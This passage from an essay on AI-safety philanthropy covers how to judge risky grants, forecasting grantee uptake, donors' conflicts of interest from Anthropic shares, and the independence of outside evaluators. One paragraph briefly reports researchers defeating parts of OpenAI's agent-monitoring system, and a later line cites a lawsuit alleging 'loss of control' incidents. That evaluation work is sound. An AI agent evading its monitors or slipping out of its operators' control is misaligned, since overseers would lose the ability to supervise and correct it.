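| Fund 50, lose one hit | 2 | $205 million | $255 million |
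| Fund 50, lose two hits | 1 | $105 million | $155 million |

The stricter filter does better only if it keeps all three hits. Yet a fund that lost one could easily believe it had improved, because its success rate would rise from 3% to 4% and the value of each dollar it granted would rise from $3.10 to $4.10. The donor would see the failures that the filter prevented but not the hit that it lost. However, losing one hit would be worth it if the money saved could produce more than about $2.10 of value per dollar elsewhere.

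Strict filters are likely to cut small grants to people without a track record. The Long-Term Future Fund has published a fictionalised list of grants that it narrowly accepted or rejected, including a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave a similar grant of $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used it to release a software library for interpretability research. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

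Manifund argues that one grant has repaid its whole regranting programme. In August 2023 its regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund values its early grant as if it were an investor's stake, and calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting.

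This calculation counts another funder's spending as a benefit. If Coefficient has overestimated Resolution, Manifund's grant no longer counts as a hit either. Manifund was raising money when it made the argument, and it chose its examples of success afterwards from 331 grants to 201 projects. The case still shows that a small early grant can support a team that a much larger funder later wants to back.

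Luck makes it hard to tell good grantmakers from bad ones. If each grant has a 3% chance of being a hit, someone who makes 20 grants has a 54% chance of having no hits. A fund that dismissed everyone without a hit after 20 grants would lose more than half of its grantmakers, even if they were all equally good.

### Why results are hard to judge in AI risk

As with nuclear war, a decade without a catastrophe would not show whether the grants had worked. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and good grants halve it, the chance of getting through ten years without one rises only from 90% to 95%.

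Feedback on smaller steps is also slow. Timaeus received its first grant three years before the merger that Manifund counts as a success. Donors who expect transformative AI within a few years may have to make most of their grants before they learn how the early ones turned out.

Some grants also do harm. Critics of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI think it helped a company that went on to speed up the race to build advanced AI. Research tools can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use tools from Neuronpedia, another early Manifund grantee, to study how their models work internally. Understanding a model better can help them find dangerous faults, but it could also help them make the model more capable.

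Policy grants can damage the policies they support. If a campaign exaggerates the evidence for a law, politicians who notice may distrust more careful groups that ask for the same law later. A funder would find this harm harder to detect than a failed experiment, because politicians seldom explain why they stopped talking to a group.

Hits-based giving works only if failed grants do no harm beyond losing the money. In the example of 100 grants, one that did $300 million of harm would cancel the gains from all three hits. Funders therefore need to be lenient about projects that are unlikely to succeed but strict about those that could do harm. For instance, they could ask one reviewer to look only for ways a grant might make things worse.

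### Stand-ins for results

Since funders can't observe the disasters they prevent, they look for earlier signs that the work is useful.

#### Uptake by companies and governments

Founders Pledge, for example, funds a public dashboard where people can compare AI test results. It points out that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has adopted a data format linked to that grant. Adoption shows that officials found the format usable, but they might have adopted it because it was free, and it may not change any decision. Likewise, companies will most readily adopt safety tools that also improve their products.

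FutureSearch tried to forecast uptake for 18 AI safety proposals. Uptake meant that a chosen outside organisation or person took a documented step that required commitment, so a passing citation did not count. FutureSearch estimated the chances at three levels of funding, and all 54 forecasts together cost only $57. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, uptake meant 250 parliamentarians signing its public statements. The estimated chance rose from 39% without a donation to 70% with $1 million.

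The forecasts show that uptake alone is a poor guide to where money helps. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had the best chance of success, at 78%, but full funding raised it by only three percentage points. The outcomes also differ in importance, so a donor can't choose based on the largest gain alone.

Nobody will know how accurate these forecasts were until the end of 2028. FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to another AI agent, which put ControlAI's chance without a donation at 55% and the GPAI Policy Lab's at 28% instead of 11%. Those differences of 16 and 17 points are about as large as the gain FutureSearch expected from giving the lab its full $2.47 million. A funder can use forecasts this uncertain to find questions to ask an applicant, but can't use them to rank proposals reliably.

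#### Findings that other teams replicate

Replication is stronger evidence than publication because another team has tested the result. It can still mislead funders if the finding applies only to older or smaller models, or answers a question that doesn't matter for safety. After the 2015 call, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy nevertheless became more worried that some applicants were relabelling research they would have done anyway, and such research could replicate without making AI safer.

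#### People trained

Training programmes can count their graduates, but some would have entered the field without help, and others will use their skills to make AI more capable. A better measure is the difference between graduates' later work and that of applicants who narrowly missed a place.

Funders can also miss good results by looking only for the ones they expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, one team reports that it began with software for clinical trials, then switched to AI safety after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two of its members later worked on interpretability at Anthropic. The grant partly failed to achieve its original plan, but a funder worried about AI might prefer this outcome.

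### Published evaluations of AI safety grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is one of the few grant reviews that include failures. Sempere, an outsider to the fund, searched the internet for the results of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
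| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, but in his own table 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear cases had also gone well, the rate would be 74%. He later learned that some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

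One clear success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere noted that the larger audience matters mainly if some viewers become researchers or donors, which he could not measure. Grantees who had already done similar work tended to do better.

He kept most of his individual verdicts private because a mistaken public judgement could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. But this also prevents other funders from checking his verdicts or learning from particular failures. A fund could publish totals and general lessons, and share the details with other grantmakers in confidence.

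Open Philanthropy was similarly cautious about naming projects in its review of the 2015 call. It thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It would probably not have funded the six projects on policy and strategy, and it thought eight grants to people in effective altruism had paid for work that might have happened anyway. It had low confidence in these judgments because it had not studied the projects in depth. One practical mistake was funding multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan their work and hiring and to get university approval for those plans.

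Regular reporting may improve. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing, and EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund with a seed grant of about $1 million. The new fund aims to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. Reports on what each grant had achieved two years later would be even more useful.

### Measurement and judgement

Ransohoff argues that measurement suited the second wave of philanthropy and that the third must rely more on judgement. She is right about grants meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. But measurement was less reliable in the second wave than her argument suggests. The Gates Foundation had plenty of test scores when it expanded small schools on weak evidence. Some third-wave work is also easy to measure. For example, funders can check whether SecureBio cuts its testing time from 14 days to three.

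Judging grants well normally takes practice. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that donors have usually been giving for five to ten years before they make a gift of $10 million or more. Many AI donors think they have less time, so they will have to rely on other people's judgement and need some way to check it.

One way for a grantmaker to check her judgment is to write down forecasts. Before each grant, she records the chance of a specific result, such as two outside groups using a new tool within two years. If she gives 20 grants a 70% chance each and her forecasts are accurate, about 14 should succeed, though chance could easily produce anything from 10 to 18. A fund therefore needs many forecasts before it can tell skill from luck. It should also follow some of the applicants it rejected, since otherwise it won't learn about good projects it turned away.

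Some applicants want published scoring criteria too, because funders often reject them without giving reasons they can act on. The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5, which let it rank them but didn't show applicants what to improve. Detailed criteria would help, though applicants might then try to maximize their score. For example, an advocacy group that earns points for meetings with politicians can arrange more meetings with less important ones. Funders can limit this by letting staff overrule a score if they explain why in writing.

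### Signs that a fund is going wrong

- Almost every grant counts as a success. Sempere found that at least six of 23 grants had fallen short. A fund with no failures is probably avoiding risky projects or accepting grantees' own accounts, as CEP's surveys did.
- Staff can't say what grantees produced. More than a third of the money in Sempere's review went to projects about which he found very little, and the fund itself should be able to find out more than he could.
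- The main proof of success is that other funders gave money later, as with Timaeus. If those funders are wrong, the mistake looks like a success.
- Reviewers nearly always agree. SFF's tracks differed by a factor of more than 80 over PIBBSS, so constant agreement suggests that the reviewers think alike or that unusual proposals never reach them.
- Researchers propose much the same work as before with a paragraph about safety added, as Open Philanthropy came to fear after the 2015 call.
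- Nobody can name a promising grant that the fund refused because it might do harm. With 100 risky grants, a single bad one could outweigh every hit.

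## Conflicts of interest and public accountability

An Anthropic founder who pays for a campaign to restrict AI may lose far more on her shares than she spends on the grant. Each founder holds about $20 billion of stock at the IPO price. Suppose a $5 million grant raises the chance of a strict new law by one percentage point, and the law would cut the share price by 30%. The grant would then reduce the expected value of her shares by $60 million. Because she has pledged 80% of her shares, $48 million of that loss would fall on her future giving and $12 million on her own wealth. This makes the conflict less selfish but harder to notice, since she can sincerely believe that a high share price is good for charity.

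Money from the same shares may also pay for groups that test Anthropic's models or criticise the company. Donors could avoid funding critics, and grantees could hold back criticism to keep their funding. Donors, grantmakers and grantees could also think so alike that they miss the same errors, which would be a problem even if none of them owned AI shares.

### Donors who avoid funding critics

Transformer reported Holly Elmore's charge that Coefficient Giving won't fund PauseAI US because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The report included a statement from Coefficient about its work with outside donors, but no response to her charge.

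Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its predecessor, Open Philanthropy, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But these ties don't prove Elmore's charge, since Coefficient may simply doubt her group's methods.

Owning AI shares doesn't always stop a donor from supporting restrictions. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and he is more willing than most funders to pay for work on limiting AI. But he had cared about AI risk for years before he invested, so thousands of newly rich employees may not act as he has.

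A fairer test will be possible once the employees have made grants for a year or two. Researchers could compare the percentage of the employees' giving that goes to groups seeking strict limits on AI with the percentage for donors who own no shares in AI companies. The groups would have to name their donors, since donor-advised funds can hide them.

### Grantees who hold back criticism

Self-censorship is difficult to study because unpublished criticism leaves no record. The nearest documented case concerns disclosure of funding. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch AI later admitted that it had made a mistake in how it disclosed this, and that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Readers had reason to doubt the scores even if they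 were accurate, though this doesn't show that Epoch changed any result.

Other groups have published unwelcome findings. In October 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, after three weeks of trying to defeat it. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Transformer and Asterisk, which both take money from Coefficient, have published criticism of large donors.

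These groups are well known and could probably survive angering a funder. A new group that gets most of its money from one funder has more to fear. An anonymous survey could ask grantees whether they have ever dropped a criticism because they worried about funding. The Center for Effective Philanthropy already surveys charities about their funders, so it could add the question cheaply.

### A shared outlook

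There is evidence that donors, grantmakers and grantees in AI safety often share the same outlook. Coefficient admits to blind spots, including its slow response to safety research that had recently become productive. A smaller fund with different judgement avoided that error.

The same people also move between funders, grantees and companies. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face breach for Redwood, is now there too. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Even Rob Reich, the best-known critic of large philanthropy in this debate, was on GiveWell's board when it spun out Open Philanthropy.

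The overlap is useful because an evaluator who doesn't know how companies train their models will miss a lot. But insiders can also reassure each other. MITRE and Our World in Data, the two organisations known to have backed away from the FTX Future Fund after noticing warning signs, both came from outside the AI safety field. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the worry that people inside a community trust its donors too easily.

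### What recipients will accept

The February 2026 update of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, requires outside reviewers of the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that depended on such donations would own no Anthropic shares, but its budget would still rise and fall with the share price.

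Recipients have very different rules about this.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No | No | Free use of companies' models |
| Epoch AI | Yes, for paid work | No published ban | Owns some AI and chip shares |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | No | No | Publishes Transformer, which Coefficient funds |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published policy in March 2026 | No published policy in March 2026 | – |

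METR has tightened its rule on donations from people at AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it would accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions. METR now excludes all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*.

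The restrictions have not left METR short of money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, before the influx of Anthropic money that other groups are waiting for. The restrictions may still have a gap, because METR accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview's. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund without choosing METR, and some of that money could reach METR.

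Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Its reason for owning AI shares amounts to mission hedging, which is sensible for a research budget but awkward for an organisation whose forecasts investors read.

#### The evaluator agreements of October and November

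Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal systems in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto their findings but can remove narrow categories of confidential information, and METR can publicly object if it thinks a cut goes too far. METR keeps the team separate from its other staff, so even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team learns.

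Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Its other partners, including Faculty and SecureBio, fit this standard less well. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks and needs the company's approval to publish. It also has a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

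In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months on the work and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

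Critics objected that Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In many cases, however, OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which staff the team can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

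METR refuses company money, but both companies still decide whether to give it access and what to show it. Donors can keep an evaluator financially independent, but only a law or a regulator could stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

### Ways to reduce the conflicts

| Remedy | Problem it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selling AI shares early | Donors' wish to protect the share price | Lost gains if the shares rise |
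| Pooled fund with an independent board | Donors' influence over particular grants | Donors lose control, and the fund needs its own staff |
| Long unrestricted grants | Grantees' fear of losing money | Funders can't easily leave a failing project |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | Less privacy, which may put off some donors |
| Donors from outside the industry | Dependence on AI fortunes | More time spent raising smaller sums |
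| Public funding | Dependence on private donors | Slower decisions and political pressure |

Selling shares would reduce an Anthropic founder's conflict of interest but not remove it. If she sold everything she had pledged to charity, she would still own about $4 billion of the company's stock, and she would still have colleagues and a reputation to protect. She would do better to let someone else decide on grants that could affect Anthropic directly.

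An independent board could make those decisions, but someone has to appoint its members. One model is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board of directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors in consultation with the company. A grantmaking fund could adopt the same rule against financial stakes but let its board members choose their successors without that consultation.

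Even a board whose members hold no shares could consist entirely of people who think alike. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* recommends that donors give up more control, as the American Fund for Public Service did in the early twentieth century. Its board included leaders whom the fund supported, among them W.E.B. Du Bois and Upton Sinclair. This brought in people whom a rich donor might have overlooked, but board members have a conflict of interest when they vote on money for their own causes. An AI fund could instead reserve some seats for experts from fields such as aviation safety or public health, who do not depend on its grants.

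Long grants give critics some security, but the pressure returns when renewal approaches. A funder can reduce it by deciding on renewal two years before the money runs out. But if a group that receives $10 million a year turns out badly after two years, a five-year grant has committed the funder to another $30 million.

Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies, and recipients can start without waiting for donors. Epoch lists gifts of $70,000 or more and names the people behind several large gifts from donor-advised funds. Readers then know that a conflict exists, though they still have to guess how much it has affected the work.

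Donors with no financial stake in AI will become harder to find now that Anthropic is publicly traded, because pension funds and foundations that invest in the whole stock market will own some of its shares. But a foundation with 2% of its money in Anthropic has much less reason to protect the company than a founder with nearly everything in it. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, neither of which got its wealth from AI.

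Governments can pay for evaluators too, and the UK AI Security Institute is among METR's funders. DeVaan, who co-wrote the Giving Pledge study, wants governments to do their own research on AI's harms instead of leaving it to AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Governments also have legal powers that charities lack. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. A court can order the company to hand over documents that it would not voluntarily show an evaluator. But governments also collect taxes from AI companies and want their own countries' companies to win, so public money doesn't guarantee neutrality.

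### Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna tried to address their own conflict of interest. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025, the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. They also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna put it in Forbes India's *Change agents*. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

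After the transfer, they can no longer get richer from Anthropic's success through this stake. The temptation was probably small anyway, because the stake equalled a little over 2% of the combined wealth of Moskovitz (about $11 billion) and Good Ventures (about $10 billion) at the time.

Their charitable budget can still grow with Anthropic's share price. The company is worth several times what it was in November 2025, so the stake is probably worth well over $1 billion if the non-profit has kept it. Coefficient expects to spend about that much on AI work this year. A grantmaker who wanted more money for good causes would have reason to hope Anthropic does well, even though nobody would profit personally.

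Outsiders can't check who controls the unnamed non-profit or whether it has sold any shares. Naming it and publishing a schedule of sales would resolve most of the remaining financial concern, but would mean giving up some privacy and any later rise in the share price. These steps would not address Coefficient's personal ties to Anthropic, which are probably the more important part of the conflict.

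Other AI donors could copy the transfer and add the safeguards it lacks. For example, an employee of an AI company could give her shares to a charity whose trustees must sell them within a year, and let people with no AI shares choose any grants to groups that evaluate her employer.

### Reich and Berger on giving and democracy

A donor could remove every financial conflict of interest and still have far more influence over public life than other citizens. Reich defines large-scale philanthropy as using private assets for public influence. He sees this as a form of power and thinks power in a democracy deserves scrutiny even when the person who holds it means well.

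Taxpayers also help pay for this giving. Suppose an American in the top tax bracket gives away $1 million in shares that cost her almost nothing. She avoids about $238,000 of federal capital gains tax, and the deduction can save her up to $350,000 of income tax. If she had sold the shares and kept the money, she would have had $762,000, so with the full deduction the gift costs her $412,000 and the government $588,000. An Anthropic founder who gives away billions would get proportionately less from the deduction, because the law limits it to a fraction of her yearly income.

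Reich would keep large foundations. He thinks they can fund experiments whose results may take decades, something elections and markets do badly. In his view, donors should then present successful experiments to the public and let a legislature decide whether to expand them. Philanthropy would have to "audition for the legitimacy" that it lacks. The Rockefeller hookworm campaign roughly fits this description because local governments took over its work, unlike the Rockefeller Foundation's study of labour disputes, which the Walsh Commission attacked.

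Berger views philanthropy from the individual donor's perspective. After meeting the philosopher Peter Singer in college, he asked what he owed to other people, and he later helped GiveWell's donors decide where to give a few hundred or thousand dollars a year. He sees large gifts the same way, as people using their own money to act on their own idea of a good world. He finds Reich's demand for public justification "almost imperial" because he thinks it leaves too little room for individual freedom.

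Berger also argues that charity can help those whom even a perfectly working democracy would neglect because they have no vote in it. Children who need a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections, and their families are too poor to interest drug companies. Farm animals can't vote anywhere, and people who would move to a city if it built more housing can't yet vote in its council elections.

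Reich accepts that people express their moral views through giving, but asks why this entitles them to tax subsidies, permanent foundations and so little accountability. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, and deciding to try it in the United States. Reich has ideas about schools too, but he can't turn them into pilot programmes. He concedes more on global poverty, because his theory assumes a democratic state and none exists for the whole world. He still regards foreign aid from donors as a second-best solution, since lasting progress needs a working government in the country itself.

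Berger's argument is stronger for vaccines than for campaigns to change American law. A vaccine greatly benefits the child who gets it and requires almost no one else to change what they do, whereas an AI law binds everyone in the country, including people who would have voted against it. The difference in scale between donors also matters, since each Anthropic founder has pledged about $16 billion, as much as 32 million people would give at $500 each.

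Berger and Reich are closer on subsidies than they first appear. Berger thinks the tax break for appreciated shares and the larger deductions for richer donors favour the wealthy more than donor-advised funds do. If Congress removed these subsidies, Reich's complaint about public money would be much weaker, but he could still object to private power.

For AI risk, Reich's approach works best where there is something to test. A foundation can pay to test disease monitoring or a new method of auditing AI companies, publish the results and ask a government to adopt it. Berger's argument applies to people in other countries, who could suffer from an American company's accident but have no say over American law. Donors who accept his argument can still misjudge those people's interests, so even they should publish their reasons and fund some people who disagree with them.

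### Government, taxes and giving away the shares

Jennifer Pahlka, who created Recoding America, responded to Ransohoff by arguing that new philanthropists should try to make government work better. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion would cover about two days. If better management made federal spending 1% more effective, the gain would be about $70 billion a year. Government can also quickly undo the effect of charity. Berger estimated that the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid came to about $40 billion a year, roughly what the new AI donors might add.

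Donors also come closest here to using power that belongs to voters, as Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, pointed out to Reich. He agreed that trying to change policy or strengthen the state increases that danger. But he supports Recoding America because it tries to repair public institutions instead of building private ones beside them, and because its work must ultimately win public approval. In AI, donors could apply the same principle by helping governments hire and train inspectors, while public officials choose the inspectors and set the rules.

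Another possibility is to tax the shares. The shares that the Anthropic founders have pledged are worth $112 billion at the IPO price. If the founders sold them at that price, they would owe about $27 billion in federal capital gains tax, and $85 billion would stay in private hands. Elected politicians would control the tax revenue, which answers Reich's main objection. Congress would have to pass a new tax to collect more, since the existing one applies only when people sell. If the founders kept the shares until they died, nobody would pay income tax on the gains, although estate tax could take up to 40% of whatever they hadn't left to charity or a spouse.

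Donors could also distribute the shares directly. Dividing the whole $470 billion equally would give each American about $1,400, or each person in the world about $60. Reich likes Michael Dell's $6 billion gift to children's savings accounts because it gives people more control over their own lives. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, thinks Elon Musk's plan to give each American child a SpaceX share worth about $150 will do "nothing" for them. She estimated that a gift of this size through a charity could save Musk about $7 billion in tax, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026).

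In the same report, Steven Dean of Boston University warned that Anthropic could take back the money in its Public Benefit Fund, because it plans to use an ordinary company instead of a charity. Distributing the fund's shares to the public would make the gift irreversible. It would also give millions of people a small financial interest in Anthropic, and some of them might oppose rules that could lower the share price.

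Taxing or distributing the shares would probably leave much less for AI risk. Families would spend their $1,400 on other things, and safety research would have to compete in the federal budget with issues that voters care about more.
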